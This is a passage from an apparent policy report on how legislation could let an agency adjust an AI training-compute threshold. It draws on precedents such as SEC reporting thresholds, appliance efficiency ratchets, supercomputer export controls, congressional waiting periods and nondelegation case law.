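It is hard to say how much the word "lesser" contributed to this outcome. Platt had expected the SEC to go ahead and lose in court. The reporting instead attributes the retreat to the companies and investors who used the data, and they might have defeated the proposal even if the SEC clearly had the power to raise the threshold. The limit did give opponents a second argument, which didn't depend on how useful the reports were. Safety reports required by an AI law would probably have fewer influential readers to defend the requirement, so a clear legal limit might matter more.

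The threshold is still $100 million, and thousands of firms now file reports that Congress originally wanted only from the largest. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) gives an average of 28,925 holdings reports a year, or about 7,200 a quarter, roughly 24 times the number of managers Congress had in mind.

A compute threshold would reach that point much sooner. It took 43 years for $100 million to shrink by a factor of 36 relative to the stock market. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will shrink by the same factor relative to them in a little over two years.

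### The appliance ratchet

The Department of Energy may tighten its minimum efficiency standards for household appliances but may not relax them. A 1987 provision, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), bars the department from issuing an amended standard that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient. A House committee explained that the rule would give everyone a stable basis for planning. A manufacturer that rebuilt its factory to meet a new standard wouldn't have to worry that the department would later relax it for competitors.

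The best-known dispute over this rule concerned central air conditioners. In its last days, the Clinton administration completed a regulation that raised their minimum seasonal efficiency rating from 10 to 13, a 30 percent increase. The Federal Register published the regulation on January 22, 2001, two days after President Bush took office. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply. The new administration postponed the regulation, and in 2002 it set the minimum at 12 instead.

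The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued along with several states. The department argued that the rating of 13 had never taken effect, so a rating of 12 strengthened the old standard of 10. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court disagreed and held that the ratchet applied as soon as the department published the final rule, even though manufacturers had years left to comply. The rating of 13 took effect in 2006.

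Without the ratchet, the Bush administration could have returned the air-conditioner efficiency standard to 10, as long as it followed the usual procedure and gave adequate reasons. The ratchet protected a strict rule from a government that wanted to relax it, but it would have protected a bad rule just as well. Suppose an AI law allowed an agency only to raise the threshold, and an outgoing administration published a rule in its final week raising it from 10^26 to 10^28. If a court followed *NRDC v. Abraham*, the next administration couldn't cancel the increase, even during a waiting period before it took effect.

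A ratchet suits appliances better than it would suit AI. An efficient motor is still efficient ten years later and usually costs less to make, so the department seldom has a good reason to lower its standard. The right compute threshold is more likely to change direction, for instance once defenders have fixed the software flaws that made a model dangerous.

There is some evidence that the department was slow to use its power. In 2007, the GAO found that the department had missed all 34 of the deadlines for appliance standards that had come due. But the department also has to show that each standard is technically feasible and economically justified, which takes years. The missed deadlines therefore don't show how much the ratchet added to the delay.

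In 2025 the Trump administration tried several ways around the appliance rule, the simplest of which was to change a definition. Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute in 1992, and officials have argued since about whether a fixture with several nozzles is one showerhead or several. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the department to repeal the definition that counted it as one. If each nozzle counts separately, a fixture with four nozzles can use 10 gallons a minute and still meet the limit.

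The next month, the department announced 47 deregulatory actions, many of them proposals to rescind appliance standards or return them to the levels Congress had written. The proposals to rescind raise the question of whether the ratchet, which forbids a weaker "amended standard", also forbids removing a standard entirely. Someone drafting a similar clause for AI would want it to cover repealing, suspending and redefining the threshold as well as amending it.

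The ratchet doesn't bind Congress. In May 2025, Trump signed joint resolutions that canceled the department's recent standards for gas tankless water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. Fixing a mistake under a ratchet requires both chambers and the president to agree, and they did so quickly in this case because one party controlled all three.

### The bank power that went unused

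The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set the original $50 billion threshold for stricter bank standards and gave the Fed power to raise it, but not to lower it. Under section 165(a)(2)(B), the Fed could raise the threshold for some of those standards if the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommended it. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, which includes the heads of the main financial regulators.

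The clause referred to a threshold above $50 billion, not above the threshold in force, so the Fed could have raised the threshold to $100 billion and later lowered it, though not below $50 billion.

The Fed doesn't appear to have used its power to raise the $50 billion threshold in the eight years before Congress changed the law. Yet in 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who led its work on bank regulation, publicly suggested a higher number, such as $100 billion. The power covered the plans that companies write for their own orderly bankruptcy, limits on exposure to a single borrower, and a few other requirements, but not the rules on capital, liquidity or stress tests, which mattered most to many banks. Using it would have required the council's agreement and a new rule, and a bank with $60 billion in assets would still have faced most of its obligations.

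The Fed also had a separate power, which was easier to use, to tailor the standards to different groups of companies. Midsize banks wanted more than that and lobbied Congress, which raised the general threshold in 2018.

The FRONTIER Act's version would be easier to use, because the Under Secretary wouldn't need another body's recommendation and all the duties depend on the same compute threshold. A regular review would also make the Under Secretary consider whether to change the threshold. But the bank example suggests that a legislature shouldn't count on an agency to relieve small developers just because the agency is allowed to.

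### A 10^26 threshold after three years

To compare the two kinds of authority, suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the trends described earlier continue for three years after it takes effect. Suppose also that the agency acts quickly and honestly but can move the threshold in only one direction.

| What the law tries to follow | Right threshold after three years | If the agency may only raise | If the agency may only lower |
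|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability, 3x less computation a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | Stuck at 10^26, 27 times too high | Can follow |
| A fixed capability, 6x less | 4.6 × 10^23 | Stuck at 10^26, 216 times too high | Can follow |
| A fixed capability, 9x less | 1.4 × 10^23 | Stuck at 10^26, 729 times too high | Can follow |
| The largest training runs, 5x more | 1.3 × 10^28 | Can follow | Stuck at 10^26, 125 times too low |

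By the end of the third year, computation has become cheap enough that a startup has trained an ordinary customer service model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Another company has used only 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but algorithms have improved sixfold a year, so its model can do roughly what a 10^26 FLOP model could do when the law took effect, including whatever Congress was afraid of.

An agency that may only raise the threshold can exempt the startup by raising it to 10^27, but it can't lower the threshold to cover the second model. Training that model would cost about $350,000 at the rental price Heim and Koessler used. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford that, and none of them would have duties under the law.

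With lower-only authority, the agency can reach the second model but can't raise the threshold to exempt the startup. Unless it could grant exemptions separately, it would have to keep regulating the more than 200 models that Epoch AI's median forecast puts above 10^26 by 2030. Its power to lower the threshold would also be less useful than it looks in the table. A threshold of 4.6 × 10^23, not far above GPT-3's training compute, would cover a huge number of harmless models. An agency that took the burden of regulation seriously would probably keep the threshold well above that level.

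In any case, a floor would eventually stop the agency from lowering the threshold further. Section 13(f) sets its floor at a tenth of the statutory number. An equivalent floor for an AI threshold of 10^26 operations would be 10^25, which the agency would reach in about 15 months if it lowered the threshold to keep up with sixfold annual progress.

### Who should have to ask Congress?

If an agency may only raise the threshold, people who think smaller models have become dangerous have to persuade Congress to lower it. Developers who want relief have to persuade Congress to raise the threshold if the agency may only lower it.

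Supporters of raise-only authority can argue that elected legislators should decide whether to impose duties on new people, while relieving people of duties is less serious. A startup that plans to stay below a statutory threshold of 10^26 FLOP can know from the statute that no agency will lower the threshold to cover it, which is useful to its investors too. The agency can also exempt many small developers without waiting for a vote.

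Financial regulators often argue that raising a reporting threshold sacrifices little coverage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a proposal from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to raise the threshold for Form PF, a report filed by advisers to private funds, from $150 million to $1 billion. The agencies estimate that the share of SEC-registered advisers who have to file would fall from 70 to 40 percent, but the reports would still cover about 94 percent of private fund assets, down from 96.

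That reasoning works for money because holdings add up, so a regulator watching the whole market can overlook the smallest ones. It works badly for dangerous capabilities, because a model with 1 percent of the computation of the largest can be the one that helps someone make a pathogen. Covering all the larger models doesn't make up for missing that one. The exemption removes a burden, but it also leaves someone else bearing a risk they may not know about.

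The best argument for lower-only authority is that companies can lobby Congress more easily than the people an unregulated model would hurt. A company that pays for audits it considers pointless knows exactly what they cost and can hire lobbyists. The people at risk mostly don't know they are at risk until something goes wrong. The agency should therefore be able to lower the threshold on their behalf, while companies that want it raised can ask Congress. Midsize banks asked Congress to raise the threshold that applied to them, and it did so in 2018.

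Small investment managers have had less success. In 2019 the National Investor Relations Institute, an association of people who handle companies' dealings with shareholders, called for legislation to raise the Form 13F threshold to $450 million and adjust it for inflation every five years. The threshold hasn't changed. Small AI developers have more in common with those managers than with a bank that has $100 billion in assets, and the largest AI companies have little reason to lobby for small developers.

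The direction also affects where the threshold should start. If the agency may only raise the threshold, Congress can start it low, at 10^25 for example, and let the agency exempt models as it learns that they are harmless. If the agency may only lower it, Congress can start it higher. Both approaches give the agency more useful room than starting at 10^26. But the SEC never lowered its threshold and the Fed apparently never raised its own, so Congress should expect the starting threshold to remain in place for some time.

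## What does notice to Congress and a waiting period achieve?

One-way authority determines which threshold changes need a vote of Congress. For changes an agency can make itself, notice and a waiting period give Congress some time to respond before a new threshold takes effect. How useful this is depends on what Congress can do in that time and what happens if it does nothing.

### Three procedures and their defaults

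Notice and delay alone is the weakest procedure. The agency sends Congress a report and waits a set number of days, and then the new threshold takes effect. Members who object can hold a hearing or threaten the agency's budget, but they have to pass an ordinary law to stop the change.

In a stronger version, the agency still reports and waits, but Congress can reject the change by joint resolution, usually under rules that bring the resolution to a vote quickly. The strongest procedure requires approval, as in S. 2938, so the new threshold takes effect only if Congress votes for it.

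| Procedure | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to get the other result |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and delay | The new threshold takes effect | An ordinary law, signed by the president or passed over a veto |
| Delay and disapproval | The new threshold takes effect | A joint resolution, often with a faster vote, signed by the president or passed over a veto |
| Approval | The old threshold stays | A joint resolution of approval, signed by the president or passed over a veto |

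The first two procedures favor the agency, because Congress usually does nothing. Disapproval is also hard to achieve when the president supports the change. Suppose the Commerce Department raises the threshold to 10^27 FLOP because the White House wants lighter regulation, and both chambers pass a resolution rejecting the change. The president, whose own Secretary made the change, will probably veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president and 34 senators can keep the new threshold in place.

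Presidents also have to report arms sales to Congress in advance. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress used to write laws that let it cancel an agency's decision without the president's approval, until the Supreme Court ruled such provisions unconstitutional in 1983. In the EU, by contrast, either the Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's change on its own.

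The Congress that meets in January 2027 would face the same difficulty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

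President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so for two years a Democratic Congress could vote to disapprove a higher threshold but probably couldn't stop it. If the change required approval, the same Congress could block it by never scheduling a vote. It could also block a change that everyone should want, if its leaders were busy or hoped to trade the vote for a concession. A Republican minority facing a Democratic president who set the threshold too low would have even less power under the first two procedures.

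Notice also achieves nothing if nobody in Congress reads it. The new Congress may be more attentive than most, since Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members, and many Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies. But the incoming leaders hadn't decided which committee would handle AI, and some committee chairs were reportedly lobbying against a special panel. A statute should therefore name the committees that receive the notice.

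### Forcing a vote

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress disapprove nearly any agency rule. The agency sends the final rule to both chambers and the GAO, and a major rule then takes effect no sooner than 60 days later. Members have about 60 days of session to introduce a resolution of disapproval, a period that can span many months.

The Act's main advantage is in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate but a disapproval resolution can pass with a simple majority. If a committee hasn't acted on the resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to take it out of committee. Debate lasts no more than 10 hours, and nobody can amend the resolution. Democrats could therefore pass one in the next Senate with their 56 votes, and the 44 Republicans could force a vote, though they would expect to lose it. The House has no equivalent procedure, so the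 majority's leaders decide whether to hold a vote there.

Fast-track rules can get a resolution to a vote, but the president can still veto it. From 1996 through 2024, Congress used the Act to overturn 20 rules, all issued by a previous president's administration or by a previous president's appointee. Presidents vetoed more than a dozen other resolutions in that time, and Congress never overrode a veto.

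The Act works best just after a change of president, partly because it gives a new Congress a fresh chance to review rules from the end of the last session. If an agency raised a compute threshold in late 2028, a new president and Congress could cancel the increase in early 2029. An increase in the spring of 2027 would be much less likely to be canceled this way.

A successful disapproval can also make later changes to the threshold harder. The Act bars the agency from reissuing the rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Suppose Congress rejects an increase from 10^26 to 10^27, and two years later the agency wants 8 × 10^26. A company or advocacy group could argue that this is substantially the same rule, so a cautious agency might leave an outdated threshold in place. An AI statute could avoid this by stating that the rejection of one number doesn't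 prevent the agency from proposing another.

A 60-day notify-and-wait clause would add no delay to a major change, because the Congressional Review Act already delays major rules by 60 days. It would add more to a smaller change. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires only a 30-day wait for smaller rules, and it waives that wait for a rule that "relieves a restriction". Raising a threshold relieves a restriction on the companies it exempts, so an agency could make a small increase effective on the day it published the rule, while a small decrease would normally have to wait 30 days.

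Congress can speed up approval votes too. For decades it has had special procedures for trade agreements, under which both chambers vote within a fixed number of days and can't amend the deal. A guaranteed vote makes an approval requirement quite different from leaving the threshold to Congress, because opponents have to vote against the change instead of ignoring it.

But each chamber can change these rules, because they are its own. In April 2008 the House suspended the timetable for a trade agreement with Colombia, and Congress didn't approve the agreement until October 2011. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, a compute threshold meant to keep up with them would have to rise about 280-fold over a delay that long.

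### The wait for faster computers

Congress has already tried requiring notice and a waiting period for a computing threshold. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997, covered exports of fast computers to about 50 countries of concern, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above a threshold initially set at 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and an arms control agency then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a license.

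Section 1211(d) of the act let the president set a new level, but only 180 days after sending four congressional committees a report that justified it. The report had to cover three subjects:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries;
- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level;
- how those uses would affect US national security.

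*New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, by the Wisconsin Project, which had recommended the controls, reports that the Clinton administration had wanted a wait of only 30 to 60 days. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, thought 180 days was too long and predicted that it would "create an incentive to do something sooner rather than later."

He was at least partly right. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes a series of increases that began in July 1999. As the first waiting period ended on February 1, 2000, the administration confirmed the new level and announced the next one.

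| Report to Congress | New level | In effect | Required wait | Next audit or testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 26, 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | About February 1, 2000 | 180 days | November 1999, during the wait |
| February 1, 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | August 14, 2000 | 180 days | May 2000, during the wait |
| August 30, 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Late February 2001, by the 180-day count | 180 days | December 2000, during the wait |
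| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | March 20, 2001 | 60 days | March 15, 2001, five days before the change |
| December 28, 2001 | 190,000 MTOPS | March 5, 2002 | 60 days | August 2002, five months after |
| February 3, 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | April 2006 at the earliest | 60 days | June 2006, after the wait |

Between the law's start and March 2002, the level rose 95-fold, or nearly threefold a year. That rate is close to the slower estimates of progress in AI algorithms, so the case is a fair test of how a waiting period works when technology moves quickly.

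Members of Congress tried to change the wait almost as soon as it applied. The day after the first report, Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2623* (1999) to amend the clause. Senator Harry Reid followed eight days later with the U.S. Senate's *S. 1483* (1999). In October 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days, but only for later reports. The full 180-day wait still applied to the level of 28,000 MTOPS, which had been reported two months earlier. By that count, that level was in effect for about three weeks before it was replaced by the next increase, which had the shorter wait.

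The wait applied only to the notification level, not to the separate threshold above which every such export needed a license. In 1998, exporters had to give notice for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and faster ones already needed a license, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Implements National Defense Authorization Act Provisions on High Performance Computers*. GAO notes that the president raised the license threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 "effective immediately", while the change to the notification level was subject to the wait. In March 2001 both levels reached 85,000 MTOPS, so no computers remained between them. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told exporters in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* that they no longer had to send the notifications.

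### What Congress got for the delay

The first wait gave Congress time to examine the change. In October 1999 the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing with Reinsch, as well as a GAO official and the head of the Wisconsin Project. The hearing record, *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999), lists a summary of findings that a member submitted, organized around the criteria in section 1211(d). Legislators had a deadline for their review, and the required contents of the report gave them a list of points to check.

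GAO's review, *Export Controls* (1999), came out a week later and found that the statutory reporting requirements for computers had not been fully addressed. Part of the problem was that the administration justified its increases by saying that computers were "widely available" or couldn't be controlled, but neither law nor regulation defined those terms, as McLoughlin and Fergusson point out.

The next two levels also had audits or testimony during their waits, but the shorter wait left Congress little time to act. GAO's testimony *Export Controls* (2001), which found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified, came five days before the new level took effect.

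The audit of the 2002 increase came five months too late. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the president's case relied on a prediction that ten named companies would be selling computers near the new level in early 2002, but only one of them was doing so in May. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase in a letter the previous August. Commerce officials told the auditors that they hadn't done a formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

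This is the clearest evidence of something like capture in this case, though it isn't proof. The State Department agreed that the report had shortcomings but defended the increase, arguing that the controls no longer worked because countries could link many ordinary computers together. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked computers weren't equivalent to a single powerful machine. The president's report to Congress didn't include either side of this argument.

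In 2006 the president changed the measure and set a new level. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president's report to Congress fell short on all three subjects. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. All but one could now go to countries such as China without a license or conditions, and the report didn't mention this. Defense officials answered that a complete list of military uses was impractical because the technology changed too fast. They may have been right, but the administration hadn't asked Congress to change the requirement.

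All five increases and the new measure took effect despite the repeated criticism. Congress shortened the waiting period instead of enforcing the reporting rules, but it did not repeal the law. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. The clause was still in the U.S. Code in September 2024, along with a 2017 memorandum in which President Trump assigned the reporting duty to the Secretary of Commerce.

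The wait therefore produced public reasons and useful audits but didn't stop any change. It may have discouraged the White House from proposing larger increases, but nobody can observe that effect. The law set no penalty for a poor report, so the waiting period ran out whether or not the report covered what Congress had asked for. In 2002 GAO suggested that Congress require full compliance before the president could change the threshold again, but the 2006 report shows that little had changed.

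For a compute threshold, Congress could write the clause so that the waiting period starts only when the report contains every required finding. It should also ask for findings an agency can make. Listing "all potential uses" of a model is as hard as listing those of a computer. An agency could more easily name the known models between the old and new thresholds, give the results of safety tests on a sample of them, and disclose which companies asked for the change and what information they supplied. An auditor could check such a report within 60 days if the agency shared its data when it proposed the rule.

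### Adding a nuclear material

Section 51 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead applies the waiting period to a change that expands regulation, as lowering a compute threshold would. The Act regulates "special nuclear material", which means plutonium and certain forms of uranium, and section 51 lets an agency add other materials to that category.

The U.S. Code's *Determination of other material as special nuclear material; Presidential assent; effective date* requires the agency, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to find that the material can release substantial quantities of atomic energy and that regulating it serves the common defense and security. The president must agree in writing. The agency then sends its decision to the energy committees of Congress and waits until Congress has been in session for 30 days. The U.S. Code (2010) applies a nearly identical procedure to new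 "source materials", the raw materials for making special nuclear material.

Requiring the president's written assent prevents an agency from acting alone. A president who agrees also becomes responsible for the decision and can't later blame the agency. For a compute threshold, this requirement would guard best against an agency that favored the companies it regulated or wanted to regulate too many, but it would offer little protection against pressure from the White House.

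Section 51 also counts days differently from the export law. It excludes days when either chamber is on a break of more than three days, so a decision sent in late July might wait until October. Today the wait would often be shorter, because the chambers hold brief formal sessions during long breaks, which keep each break to three days. The export law excludes only the days after Congress's final adjournment of a session. If its 60-day wait began on August 1, it would include the whole summer recess, leaving members only a few weeks in Washington to react.

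The agency has never used section 51 to add a material, probably because the list of materials that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction has changed little since 1954, and not because of the wait. A 30-day wait does almost no harm when the facts stay the same for decades, but the right compute threshold for AI keeps changing during the wait.

### What the delay costs

If the right threshold changes by a factor of r each year, it changes by a factor of r^(d/365) over a wait of d days. The table uses the rates from earlier in the report. The right threshold falls over time if the law is aimed at a fixed capability and rises if it is aimed at the largest training runs.

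| Wait | Fixed capability, 3x a year | Fixed capability, 6x | Fixed capability, 9x | Largest training runs, 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 180 days | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A 60-day wait adds a small error to the threshold. The error is smaller than the uncertainty about the right threshold, and legislators can easily introduce a larger one by rounding to a power of ten. A 180-day wait adds a larger error. If an agency decides that 10^26 FLOP is right for a law aimed at the largest training runs, the right number will be about 2.2 × 10^26 when the rule takes effect 180 days later.

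The rulemaking before the wait usually causes more delay than the wait itself. If the agency takes a year to finish the rule, the right threshold rises fivefold in that time. A 60-day wait brings the increase to 6.5-fold, and a 180-day wait brings it to about 11-fold. Congress could avoid most of the extra delay by starting the wait when the agency publishes its proposed rule, so that the committees review the proposal while the public comments on it. If the final threshold differed much from the proposed one, a second wait of perhaps 30 days would let the committees review the change.

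An agency can also allow for the delay by choosing the threshold it expects to be right on the day the rule takes effect. The delay then causes an error only if the forecast is wrong. If the agency predicts that training runs will grow fivefold a year and they grow fourfold, a 180-day forecast is off by only about 12 percent. But relying on a forecast gives companies more influence, because they know their own plans and the agency doesn't. For example, the companies that wanted the 2002 export increase supplied the prediction behind it, which turned out to be wrong.

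Delays don't build up if the agency keeps sending reports. The Clinton administration announced its second increase as soon as its first waiting period ended, and it could have announced it earlier. An agency that updated its threshold every few months would always be about one waiting period behind.

### Should only increases have to wait?

The export law imposed a waiting period on any new speed level, whether higher or lower. For the list of countries, it delayed only changes that loosened the law. The president could add a country immediately, but removing one took 120 days.

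There is a good case for treating a compute threshold the same way, with a waiting period for increases but not for decreases. Delaying an increase keeps some harmless models under the law for a few more months. If the law requires an outside audit every six months, as the Great American AI Act draft does, a 180-day wait means roughly one more audit for a company that is about to be exempt. Delaying a decrease could leave the developer of a dangerous model with no safety duties while the model is on the market, and a developer who knew the date of the change could hurry to release such a model first.

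A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. As in the earlier example, suppose missing dangerous models does 4 units of harm a year and covering harmless ones does 1. Suppose also that a bad change would last two years before anyone fixed it. Let q be the share of changes that are wrong and that Congress would stop if it had 180 days. For simplicity, assume the other changes are all correct, so the wait only delays them.

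For an increase, stopping a bad change prevents 8 units of harm, and delaying a good one causes 0.49 units. The wait is worthwhile if Congress stops at least 6 percent of increases, the point at which 8q exceeds 0.49(1 − q), where q is the share stopped. For a decrease, stopping a bad change prevents only 2 units and delaying a good one causes 1.97, so Congress would have to stop about half of them. With a 60-day wait, the required shares fall to 2 percent of increases and 25 percent of decreases.

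With only notice and a waiting period, Congress may stop even fewer than 6 percent of changes, since it stopped none of the export increases. The waiting period therefore needs another justification, such as getting better reasons from the agency or creating a public record that a later Congress can use. Congress could stop a larger share if changes required its approval or if it had a reliable way to disapprove them, but disapproval is unreliable whenever the president supports the change and can veto it.

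The weights could also be wrong. A legislator who worries more about overreach might say that covering harmless models does as much damage as missing dangerous ones. With equal weights, the calculation gives about 20 percent for both increases and decreases under a 180-day wait, so there is no reason to treat them differently.

A stronger objection is that companies need time to comply. A startup with a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP can't hire an auditor and write a safety plan on the day an agency lowers the threshold to 10^25. But Congress can give newly covered companies time without delaying every duty. They could have to identify the model and report serious incidents immediately, but complete an audit only after the duty to do so starts 180 days later. Under a bar on deployment like the one in S. 2938, the new threshold could apply at first only to models that companies hadn't yet released.

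The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay would give Congress time, but the Act would not require a report to Congress. Requiring one would add little work and would let the committees use that time.

### Emergency exits

If the waiting period applies only to increases in the threshold, the law has little need for an emergency exception. An increase exempts a whole class of models at once, and it's hard to imagine an emergency that would require that. An agency might urgently need one particular model, for instance to help repair software during a cyberattack, but a temporary waiver for that model would be enough.

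A law that delays decreases in the threshold needs a way to shorten or waive the wait. The export law had no such provision for a new speed level, whether the level was going up or down. Section 51 does, and it lets the energy committees shorten or waive the 30 days by written resolution. But Congress may be slow to act when a quick decision is needed, and a committee's power to waive a law raises constitutional questions.

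The Congressional Review Act lets the president issue an executive order putting a major rule into effect before the waiting period ends. The permitted grounds include national security and an imminent threat to health or safety. Congress can still disapprove the rule afterward.

Presidents can interpret this kind of exception broadly. Before the 2019 vetoes, the Trump administration skipped the usual review period for the arms sales by declaring an emergency over threats from Iran. The Arms Export Control Act allows this but doesn't define an emergency, and many members of Congress from both parties thought there wasn't one.

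An exit for a compute threshold should therefore allow only decreases, and only on narrow grounds, such as evidence from testing that models below the current threshold can substantially help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. The agency should have to give the committees its evidence within a few days. The export law is a useful model for this because it required each report to be unclassified but allowed a classified supplement.

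Skipping a 60-day wait in an emergency doesn't help much if the agency still needs a year to propose a rule and answer comments. The agency would also need permission to issue the emergency threshold without proposing it first, and to take comments afterward.

The emergency threshold should also expire, but the Federal Reserve's 180-day limit would be too short. Even an uncontested rule would probably take about a year, so coverage would lapse for around six months before the permanent threshold was ready. Allowing one renewal, for a total of 360 days, would roughly close that gap, but only if the agency started the ordinary rulemaking on the first day.

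## Would the courts uphold these limits and enforce them?

A company that objects to a new threshold could argue that the Constitution bars Congress from letting an agency set one, or that the agency broke the limits Congress wrote. The first argument would probably fail under current law. The second is more likely to succeed, especially if the limits are numbers, but only someone entitled to sue can bring it.

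### How much guidance must Congress give?

Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not transfer it to anyone else. Under this rule, called the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can still leave agencies some discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts ask whether Congress made clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its power ends.

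Chief Justice William Howard Taft introduced the phrase in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). A 1922 law required the president to adjust tariffs to offset differences between American and foreign production costs, but by no more than 50 percent of the rate in the statute. President Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from 4 cents a pound to 6, the most the law allowed. Congress had in effect given the president a range of 2 to 6 cents for that duty. The Court unanimously upheld the law.

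Today's justices disagree about how much that band mattered. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Phone companies pay a share of their revenue into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that share every quarter. It had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent. The challengers called the payment a tax and argued that Congress had to set a rate or a numerical cap.

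Six justices disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that the usual test doesn't require a number, and that a number alone might not limit an agency. Congress could satisfy the challengers by letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, which would leave the FCC as free as before. Similarly, a compute band wide enough to last five years, from around 10^21 to 10^29 FLOP, would barely limit the agency.

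The statute told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, and the Court read that word as both a floor and a ceiling. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and they order 500 pizzas, they haven't followed your instructions. A verbal standard in an AI law could work the same way. The FRONTIER Act has no numerical ceiling, but it requires the threshold that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. An official who raised the threshold to 10^28 and exempted models known to be dangerous would arguably violate that standard. Judges would find it much harder to decide whether 10^27 was too high than to recognize an obvious excess like the 500 pizzas.

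The Court also accepted that the FCC could change which services it subsidized as technology advanced, because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. This helps the case for an adjustable compute threshold, which also has to change as technology advances.

How much guidance Congress must give an agency depends on how much power it grants. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court said Congress must give substantial guidance on setting national air quality standards, but need not give any on defining "country elevators", a type of grain elevator exempt from certain pollution rules. A clause that lets an agency exempt a few AI developers is closer to the elevator definition, while one that lets it extend a bar on deployment to thousands of companies is closer to the air standards.

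The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for lack of guidance, both in 1935. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would let the FTC change its threshold "as the Commission considers appropriate", gives less guidance than most of the bills. It would probably still survive, because courts read such phrases together with the purpose of the whole statute. S. 2938 hardly raises the problem, because Congress itself would have to enact the new definition.

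### If the test became stricter

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide whether sex offenders convicted before it passed had to register. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented. He would require Congress to make the policy decisions itself, but would let it leave an agency to fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that Justice Alito voted with the majority but said he would support reconsidering the Court's approach.

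A floor and a ceiling would help under this test. In his 2025 dissent, Gorsuch argued that the law in *Hampton* was acceptable because it let the president change the tariff only within numerical bounds, and only if he found specific facts. The majority answered that the *Hampton* ruling "in no way hinged" on a number. If Congress wrote both bounds and required findings into an AI law, whether the law passed the test wouldn't depend on which side was right about *Hampton*.

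A floor and a ceiling alone might not satisfy Justice Gorsuch, because choosing a number between them could still be a policy decision. A safer clause would also name the fact the agency has to find: "If tests show that models below the threshold give substantial help with building a biological weapon, the Secretary shall lower the threshold to cover them, but not below 10^25 FLOP." Under this clause, Congress decides which danger matters, and the Secretary finds out how much computation produces it.

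The width of the band could also matter. In *Hampton* the highest permitted rate was three times the lowest, whereas a band from 10^25 to 10^27 spans a factor of 100. This is another reason to prefer a floor and ceiling that move on a schedule in the statute, because the agency's range at any moment can then be narrower and Congress has chosen the pace of change.

Only Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in 2025, so there doesn't seem to be a majority for a stricter test. Roberts, who had joined the *Gundy* dissent, voted to uphold the FCC's power. But the challengers hadn't asked the Court to replace the existing test, so his vote doesn't show how he would rule if someone did.

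A court might strike down the agency's power to change the threshold. Congress can prepare for this by writing a starting number into the statute and stating that the rest of the law would survive. The threshold would then stay at 10^26. If the statute instead left the agency to choose the first number, the law might have no threshold.

### Delaying a rule and canceling it

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress may delay an agency's rule, but one chamber can't cancel it alone. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such a decision, and the House did. The Supreme Court ruled that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which is a legislative act, and that Congress can legislate only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to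 the president.

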